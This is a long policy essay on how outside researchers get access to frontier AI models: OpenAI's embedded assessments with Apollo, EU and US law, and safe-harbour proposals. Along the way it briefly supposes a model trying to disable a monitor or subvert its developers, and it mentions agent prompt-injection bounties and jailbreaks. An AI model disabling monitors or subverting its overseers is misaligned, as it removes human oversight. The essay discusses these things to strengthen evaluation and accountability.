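Assessors embedded at OpenAI can talk to employees less freely than the word "embedded" suggests. They have no access to Slack, where employees discuss problems informally. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a retelling of NPR's reporting, reports that assessors have to involve OpenAI's management before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on a list of pre-approved employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research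 group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that the industry has no established standard for embedded evaluation.

Korbak complained that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Balesni said that, in the week of the firings, auditors had been negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three fired researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their central complaint. Unlike employees, assessors can't message OpenAI staff without asking management.

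### What Apollo negotiated

Apollo Research obtained two safeguards that METR and Redwood had lacked in their summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess, which it calls "meta-transparency".

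The ban on redacting unfavourable findings is difficult to enforce. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Nearly everything about how a company trains its best model is intellectual property, so OpenAI could nearly always give a permitted reason for a redaction. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do cover dispute resolution, as well as conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

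The right to explain redactions is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to prove OpenAI's motive. Suppose Apollo found that a model had tried to disable a monitor during internal use. OpenAI could have the transcript removed, but Apollo could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that OpenAI had withheld the evidence.

A similar rule covers interviews. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours, but if an employee reveals something alarming and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can publish the claim only if it has the access to check it.

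Neither safeguard helps with facts that Apollo never comes across. A narrow scope can hide more than redaction, because an assessor can at least describe the gap a redaction leaves.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, about two weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. Infobae, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their makers' goals.

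Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and can contact staff, and Apollo can ask for more. OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

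Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo to test what it is supposed to. Its researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Meinke and Chen may both be describing the same offer accurately. Neither has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has set a firm limit or hasn't finished negotiating. But even extensive data from the largest training run would cover only one run.

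The scope of access is also especially important because the claims being tested are negative. OpenAI says that training did not encourage its models to subvert their developers and that the models haven't tried to do so in internal use. A single run could disprove the first claim if Apollo found that it rewarded subversion. It couldn't prove the claim, because another stage of training might have encouraged the behaviour, and it would provide little evidence about what models do when employees use them. Narrow access would suit OpenAI if it only wanted a report that finds no proof of wrongdoing, but Apollo can't clear the models without the wider access that Meinke is asking for.

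### Depth in exchange for control

By the standard set out earlier, a study is independent if the provider doesn't decide its subject, method or publication. A researcher who pays for an ordinary account comes closer to that standard than most embedded evaluators. The usage policy restricts the researcher's methods, but OpenAI doesn't choose the question or edit the paper. The Hugging Face investigators had limits on subject, method and publication. METR at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the standard, since it could choose which findings to publish outside the excluded categories.

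Embedded evaluators have still published work that hurt the companies hosting them. The Wall Street Journal credits the Hugging Face report with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months later, which is good evidence that one damaging report doesn't end the relationship. Meinke also criticised OpenAI in public while his team was still negotiating access, so depending on the company did not silence him.

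Companies need the evaluators too. OpenAI gains little from an assessment by a group nobody has heard of, and if METR or Apollo stopped working with it, the news would hurt the company more than most of their findings would. This gives the few well-known groups bargaining power that a graduate student with a $1,000 grant doesn't have.

The evaluators' bargaining power is limited because very few companies could host them. METR's study in February and March covered four companies. If it lost one, it would lose a quarter of its subjects, and it couldn't replace that access by buying an account. An evaluator in that position can be careful about tone without being threatened, as the footnote in the Hugging Face report illustrates.

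The companies also choose which subjects get deep access. OpenAI's four agreements concern alignment, safeguards and training. Mowshowitz points out that none of them provides for testing whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They also don't cover bias, copyright or the effects of chatbots on their users, so critics who work on those subjects still have only the access that comes with an account or a grant.

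OpenAI and Transluce both intend to run a second assessment in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. Transluce therefore has to judge OpenAI's alignment tests while hoping for much better access to them. If its first report is harsh and the second assessment still goes ahead as planned, that would be evidence that evaluators can criticise OpenAI without losing access.

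## What does the law require, and does it protect critics?

American law doesn't require AI companies to let outsiders study their models, so OpenAI and Anthropic could legally have refused most of the access described so far. European law requires more, but its strongest new powers belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than researchers. Companies can also act against critics who study their models uninvited, from closing their accounts to suing them.

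### The Commission's power to test models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. According to *Article 92*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents it has already requested don't settle the question, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that doesn't give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

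The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. By contrast, METR and Redwood had to test OpenAI's monitoring system on OpenAI's own devices.

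The Commission chooses its experts through a public call, from a standing list, or from its scientific panel. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with the companies they assess, and in favour of an academic who has only ever paid for an account. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but it can't veto a critic, because the Commission will end an appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the expert unsuitable.

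But critics can't start an evaluation either. The AI Office decides which model to examine and why, and the experts it appoints work on the Commission's behalf. These experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the articles on experts give them no right to publish. An academic critic appointed as an expert could therefore see more of a model than METR sees at Anthropic, but be able to tell the public much less about it.

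### What companies promise evaluators in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter contains the most direct protection for critics in any of these rules.

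Signatories agree to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators in retaliation for testing a model or publishing findings. I read "technical" action as including account closure, which most suspended researchers have faced.

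In return, evaluators must meet five conditions, including not deliberately disrupting the service and not misusing confidential user data. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but the company can't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. These terms are better than those most embedded evaluators have, and the free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet them.

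The Code's promise protects evaluators whom the company has selected, so a researcher who buys an account and publishes a jailbreak probably can't rely on it. Companies don't have to give evaluators access to a model that counts as no riskier than one already assessed. The Code doesn't define an "adequate" number of evaluators, and it names no outside body to decide whether an evaluator has broken the conditions. One condition prohibits activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, which a nervous company could apply to a lot of red teaming.

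The Code also requires outside evaluations before release, with a similar exemption for models that are no riskier than an earlier one. A signatory may go ahead without them if it searches for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the model is safe enough. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. These requirements are sensible for people handling an unfiltered model, but they favour established organisations over students with good ideas.

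The obligations cover few companies and few subjects. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. Midjourney probably isn't one of them. The chapter's four compulsory subjects are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, so an artist studying copyright would struggle to qualify as an evaluator. The Code gives evaluators no way to appeal a signatory's refusal, although the Commission could treat the refusal as a reason to look more closely at the company's compliance with the Act.

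### Researchers' right to data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Under Article 40, researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to minors, can get data from these services in two ways.

For data that isn't public, researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them. The company never chooses the researcher. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. This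 route has been fully open only since October 2025.

Researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on the service. They don't need an affiliation, so freelance journalists and non-profit groups can qualify.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the obligations apply from January 2027. The Commission considers it a "hybrid service" because it can answer questions and search the web, according to the Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put ChatGPT's search users in the EU at 159.1 million in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

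The vetted route could give outsiders usage data without OpenAI choosing who receives it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that often criticises technology companies, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

However, the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would also help researchers who want data about it. The Commission hasn't settled this. The legal scholar Tobias Mast calls the classification defensible, according to the Science Media Center's summary of his comments in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026), but notes that its consequences depend on how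 the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

Article 40's route for public data may turn out to be nearly useless for chatbots, since users' conversations are private. The article is about data, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to supply an unfiltered model or keep a red teamer's account open.

### What happened when X refused

X has shown how long a company can go without complying with Article 40. Marsh and Seiling (2026) review the Commission's decision against it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For five months after companies had to start sharing public data with researchers, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on applications part-time. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the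 application on another. Meanwhile, it sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It also said a company can't charge researchers for public data, require an affiliation, or reject them because they live outside the EU. X had 90 working days to fix its treatment of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

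X's remedy will be late and may be incomplete. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted a plan in which X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, more than three years after the duty began. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

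Researchers did better by suing, though not at first. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, won a preliminary injunction against X in 2025, but the court lifted it because the case wasn't urgent enough. The judges did accept that the group could invoke the DSA, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group access without quota limits until 30 June, so that it could study risks around the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). *Data access under the DSA*, by the group's law firm, Hausfeld, discusses the case as one about a "subjective right", which a person can enforce in court without waiting for a regulator.

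Getting access doesn't guarantee good data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) recorded what test accounts saw on Instagram and TikTok during two elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts that users had seen. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. They could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves. Nobody could do that with other people's ChatGPT conversations, so researchers will have to trust OpenAI's data much more.

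### Can a company sue a researcher in the United States?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. It forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have. Violations can be crimes, and a company can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, including what it spent investigating the intrusion.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use access they have for a forbidden purpose. So a customer who red teams a model through an ordinary account probably isn't hacking, even if the usage policy forbids the prompts. The court left open whether contract terms alone can put part of a computer off limits.

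Researchers are at more risk once a company has told them to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Someone who opens a new account after a ban, as Southen did at Midjourney, could face a similar claim.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy makes it much less likely that an honest tester will go to prison. But it binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still prosecute under their own laws, and the department can change it. The definition is also about security, so it fits someone who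 finds that a chatbot leaks passwords better than someone who gets past its filters to measure racial bias.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Researchers worried that a provider could argue that its safety filter is such a measure and that a jailbreak bypasses it. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If it counted each prompt as a violation, the 30,000 prompts needed to look for a 1-in-10,000 failure would cost the researcher at least $6 million.

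Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. In 2024, petitioners asked for one covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea. The Librarian refused on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. She recognised the value of the research, but concluded that the obstacles came from the companies' terms and their control over accounts, not from section 1201. She also thought that several common techniques, including jailbreak prompts, didn't appear to bypass an access control.

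That was probably right. An exemption would have removed a legal threat without restoring any suspended accounts. The reasoning gives researchers a useful argument if a provider sues them, but it doesn't bind courts as an exemption would have.

Neither law stops a provider from closing a critic's account. The First Amendment protects speech only from the government. The closest protection may be the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard contract terms that forbid or penalise customers' reviews, including assessments of a product's performance. A provider therefore couldn't easily enforce a clause against publishing unflattering results, but the Act doesn't specify whether closing a reviewer's account counts as a penalty.

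### American rules on outside assessors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. A company could probably comply by admitting that it had done very little outside testing, though it must follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but researchers can't sue. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

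SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to act on it. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the law wouldn't clearly protect an OpenAI employee who took a concern to METR. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to have that sort of conversation.

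New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, but like California's law, it gives outside researchers no right of access.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method.

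Each company can therefore choose its own assessor and negotiate the scope. OpenAI did this in four agreements in November, which led within weeks to the dispute over how much Apollo could see. The accord justifies an outside group's involvement but does not help the group in a dispute over access.

### The United Kingdom

No British statute requires AI companies to let researchers or the government test their models. The AI Security Institute needs the companies' agreement to test them, so it had no legal remedy when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving it.

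In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give independent researchers information about online safety. These regulations could eventually resemble Article 40 of the DSA, but they would cover chatbots only as far as the Online Safety Act does. British researchers started out with less protection from hacking law than American ones, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 included no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one.

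### Does the law mainly help governments and invited assessors?

For access to the models themselves, yes. The table compares the rules by who can use them.

| Rule | Who gets access | Can an uninvited critic claim it? | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | No, but critics can answer a call for experts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
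| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company selects | They can apply, but the company chooses | No appeal; the Commission may investigate |
| DSA, non-public data | Researchers a national regulator has vetted | Yes, if they belong to a research organisation | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| DSA, public data | Researchers who meet the conditions | Yes, even without an affiliation | The same fine; researchers have also won in court |
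| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody; companies disclose their use of outside assessors | No | Penalties only for breaking the disclosure and safety rules |
| White House Accord | An assessor the company works with | No | No legal penalty |
| UK arrangements | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No | No legal penalty |

The DSA is the important exception, which legislators created with social media in mind. It lets a hostile researcher get data without the company's approval, but it covers only the largest services and leaves out most of what AI safety researchers want, such as unfiltered models and activations. A sociologist studying how ChatGPT affects its users could soon have a stronger legal claim to access than a computer scientist testing its safeguards.

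Government access is an imperfect substitute because governments have their own interests. The Commission could appoint a company's harshest critic, but it could also decide not to examine a model during trade negotiations with Washington. The June directive that took Fable 5 offline also cut off independent researchers.

### Should researchers have a legal right of access?

The main argument for a statutory right is accountability. Companies choose most of their own examiners, and they can withdraw a voluntary programme whenever it becomes expensive or embarrassing, as Twitter did with its free data in 2023. A right would also let rejected researchers challenge the refusal in court. When OpenAI put off Marcus and Davis in 2020, they could only complain in an article, whereas Democracy Reporting International went to court and got its data.

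Security is the best argument against a legal right of access. A right to unfiltered models would give many more people access to dangerous capabilities. Some of them would be careless, and an affiliation doesn't prove good intentions. This objection is much weaker for a right to use the ordinary product. The company already considers that product safe to sell to millions of strangers, so letting a known critic keep an account adds very little risk.

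Companies also have real trade secrets, such as a model's architecture, and a competitor could pose as a researcher to get them. The DSA lets a regulator weigh a company's trade-secret claim and requires the company to suggest an alternative. That seems better than taking the company's word, since X refused researchers data that it was selling to other customers.

Vetting applications would also take a lot of staff time. If Anthropic received 2,000 applications a month and each took two hours to assess, the work would occupy about 25 full-time staff. A regulator would have the same problem with fewer resources. In 2025 the Code of Practice's drafters were already urging the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people just to handle its existing duties. Companies could pay for the vetting through a levy, but a small developer would find that harder to afford than OpenAI would.

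A right of access to AI models also has to work quickly to be useful. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months after releasing it, while the Commission took more than two years to fine X and will have waited more than three for a remedy. If a researcher had to fight that long for access to a model, it would probably be retired before they got it. This is more a reason for short deadlines and temporary court orders, like the one in Berlin, than a reason to have no right at all.

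The United States is unlikely to pass such a law soon. In 2021, senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have had the National Science Foundation review researchers' requests for social media data, but Congress never passed it. The current administration has sided with X in court. European researchers may therefore be the first to find out how useful a legal right to study a chatbot is, when ChatGPT's obligations begin in January.

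## How could access be arranged so that a company cannot choose its critics?

Companies could give up some of their control over researchers without waiting for a law. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2023, which differ mainly in who makes each decision. If a company only promises not to sue, it still decides whom to admit, whom to suspend and what an invited evaluator may examine. If it lets universities admit researchers, it no longer decides whom to admit. If it publishes a model's weights, it gives up nearly all of these decisions for that model.

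### Promising not to sue

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal safe harbour for AI companies in 2024. Under it, a company promises not to sue researchers under section 1201, the US law against bypassing technical protections, and to treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company confirms that the research was in good faith.

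In return, researchers report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid other people's data and don't disrupt the service. Anyone who follows these rules qualifies, so the company doesn't need a list of approved people and doesn't check anyone in advance. Researchers have to show that they followed the rules only if a dispute reaches court.

This design answers the objection that it would help criminals fairly well. Someone who uses a model to write malware for a theft breaks the rules and gets no protection, and probably wasn't worried about a lawsuit over terms of service anyway. Longpre and colleagues accept that others may weigh the risks differently, and they call for more empirical research on the trade-off. They also point out that a company's promise can't prevent criminal prosecution. In some countries, generating certain images is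 a crime even for a tester.

If a company can decide after reading a paper that the researcher acted in bad faith, its promise of a legal safe harbour protects only researchers whose papers it can tolerate. Longpre and colleagues therefore consider the most important condition of a safe harbour to be that the company doesn't have sole discretion to judge good faith.

HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws to businesses, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, exempt them from some restrictive terms, and support them if third parties sue. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which earlier promises to security researchers mostly didn't cover.

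HackerOne advises that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne recommends that they look to best practices and standards. That is better than letting the company decide alone, but HackerOne doesn't name an arbitrator, so a company could still insist on its own reading.

Companies have to switch on HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older version for security research is on by default in new programmes. Once the AI version is on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes it harder for a company to drop the promise quietly when a critical paper appears. HackerOne doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the AI version. It lists Anthropic among its customers, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*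 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

### Promising not to suspend

A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend researchers who follow the rules. It would probably help more people than a legal one, because companies close accounts much more often than they sue. In Longpre and colleagues' version, the company makes "all reasonable efforts to not penalize" researchers' accounts. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that "it may be against the interests of our company", and to reinstate anyone it has penalised by mistake. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the same researchers say such a promise should rule out penalising researchers by limiting how many requests their accounts can send.

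A company can't keep this promise unless it can tell researchers from criminals, so Longpre and colleagues propose registration. Before starting, researchers submit a form giving their names, API key, institution, topic and timetable, and listing the sensitive subjects they will test in breach of the usage policy. When the company's systems flag an account, its staff check for a form and can suspend the account if there isn't one.

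If there is a form, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried after these checks, it may suspend the account, but it has to tell the institution why. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an impartial outsider, who should decide within about 30 days.

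An impostor would need a recognised institution to confirm the project. A criminal could steal a professor's login, but if the professor had registered a study of political bias, a request for malware would fail the second check. The arrangement would be harder on people without an institution. A freelance artist like Southen would have needed a university or nonprofit to sponsor him.

More seriously, registration gives the company a list of its likely critics and what each plans to test. A hostile company could fix the weakness before the study began, or serve a different model to that researcher's API key. An outside body could hold the forms instead, and release one only after the researcher's prompts had set off the company's filters and led it to flag the account.

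The work of reviewing appeals shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from all users in the second half of 2025. If one in 100 had come from registered researchers, there would have been 520, or 20 a week. At three hours each, fewer than two full-time reviewers could handle them.

A 30-day wait for an appeal decision is a bigger problem for researchers than for companies. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so an appeal could use up half the time left for an experiment. Researchers could keep their access during the appeal unless the company shows the reviewer evidence of immediate danger.

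### What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have added ways to report flaws in their models, but neither has fully adopted either safe harbour.

OpenAI has the better legal promise. The late 2025 version of its rules on Bugcrowd, another platform for reporting flaws, extends its safe harbour to "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". The policy takes precedence over any other agreement it conflicts with, apparently including OpenAI's usage policy. However, researchers must keep flaws confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do that within 90 days, but researchers still may not publish if it misses the target.

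In March 2026, OpenAI began paying outsiders to report some safety problems as well as security flaws. For example, it pays for reports of hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It also pays for reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. Less than two years earlier, it had threatened users who tried to make o1-preview reveal its reasoning. Jailbreaks don't qualify, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers have to apply to join. SecurityWeek reports that the programme follows the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions.

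Anthropic still uses the wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In the rules of its public bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic keeps the same discretion and excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, although it invites people to email it about such problems.

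Someone who publishes a jailbreak is therefore probably outside Anthropic's promise not to sue. People who find an ordinary security flaw can't tell anyone until Anthropic gives written permission, and Anthropic sets no deadline for doing so. Neither document includes a promise about accounts.

In the bounty's public record from May, the fields for both of HackerOne's safe harbours are blank. The record for the programme that the bounty replaced listed the safe harbour for security research as active (Anthropic, 2026). The blank fields might only mean that nobody had filled them in.

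Anthropic gives some outsiders explicit permission to attack its models. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get free access to a copy of its most advanced deployed model, with the same filters. They can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful questions. But they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't disclose details of the filters or the models, and they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

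This arrangement works well for finding dangerous flaws but badly for criticism. A participant who discovered that Anthropic's filters were much weaker than advertised could tell the public that the programme exists and that they took part, but not what they had found. Confidentiality makes sense while a jailbreak for weapons information still works, but it is much harder to justify once the jailbreak stops working.

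### Publishing the criteria and hearing appeals

A company that wants to keep choosing which researchers get access could still make its choices easier to check. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it publish its selection criteria, answer within a set time, give a reason for each decision and let outsiders see the results. Ideally, an independent body would also review appeals. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a fast track for researchers whose accounts a company has suspended.

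This arrangement is the easiest to adopt because the company gives up very little. A company could also comply without changing anything. OpenAI already says publicly that it looks for proposals that fit its priorities, and it could use that criterion to reject every study of its own failures. A reviewer who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its criteria would have to uphold the rejections.

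Reviewers would be more useful if they could compare rejected proposals with accepted ones, for example by scoring a sample of both without seeing the applicants' names or the company's decisions. If the company had rejected many proposals that the reviewers scored highly, and most of those were about its own failures, it would have to explain the pattern. This check would catch unconscious favouritism as well as deliberate exclusion. It wouldn't give anyone more credits, so a company with money for 50 grants would still turn down a lot of good work.

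### Letting an outside body admit researchers

The more ambitious designs take decisions about access away from the company. Bucknall and Trager propose that providers build a research API, which would offer researchers more than customers get, such as stable older models and more flexible fine-tuning. An internal board, independent of the company's own research, could decide case by case who uses it, or an independent organisation could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. The internal board would be quicker to set up, but the company would presumably appoint its members.

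Longpre and colleagues want universities, government bodies and nonprofits to decide which of their researchers get access. Each organisation would receive API keys and be responsible for any misuse. They argue that this would scale well because the organisations would review applications in exchange for access. They cite the University of Michigan, which acted as the intermediary for data from Meta's 2020 election studies, but this precedent is limited because Meta could still refuse the academics' requests for data.

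A company could defeat this design by choosing only friendly universities. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that the US National AI Research Resource help choose the partners, which would include international universities and nonprofits such as the open research group EleutherAI. Harrington and Vermeulen address seven of their recommendations to companies and the eighth, an independently mediated access programme, to policymakers. They expect their most ambitious proposals to need government intervention, and the companies' record since 2024 supports that expectation.

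An outside body could also give researchers access to sensitive parts of a model, as long as it matched the level of access to the researcher. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving the least access that a project needs, and reserving the riskiest kinds for people who have earned more trust or signed confidentiality agreements. They also describe an approach from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. Researchers would write their audit code using fake pieces of the system, and the code would then run remotely on the real one, so they would get results without holding the weights. Bucknall and Trager admit that deciding who belongs in each tier, and what counts as research, would raise difficult questions of fairness. Confidential information could also limit what researchers can publish.

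If universities are responsible for misuse, and a whole university can lose access because of one student's experiment, administrators have a strong reason to reject red teaming, which is the work that most needs protection. The agreement could avoid this by requiring the company to suspend individuals instead of institutions and to give the university its evidence of misuse.

The company could also gain undue influence over the intermediary. Universities take grants from AI companies, and many prominent researchers on social media have had ties to the industry. An intermediary that depends on one provider for its credits would be much like METR, which can't easily do without access to a company's models. Governments or foundations could fund the intermediary instead, and it could publish its decisions.

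Having several intermediaries would help too. If three bodies each have a 30% chance of rejecting a particular critic and decide independently, the chance that all three reject them is 2.7%, but it is still 30% if they all defer to the same company. Bucknall and Trager warn that a single central organisation could give the leading firms more power or make it harder for new ones to compete, and using several bodies would also reduce that risk.

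A company could also run a slightly different model on a separate research API, because all the users are researchers and it knows that it is being tested. Bucknall and Trager note that the research API could instead share its underlying systems with the commercial API, although a separate service may be more secure. The shared version is better for critics, because they want to know how the product behaves for customers.

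### Reporting flaws through a shared system

After finding a flaw, a researcher has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form. Providers would run reporting programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbours. Better infrastructure would pass reports on to everyone a flaw might affect, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

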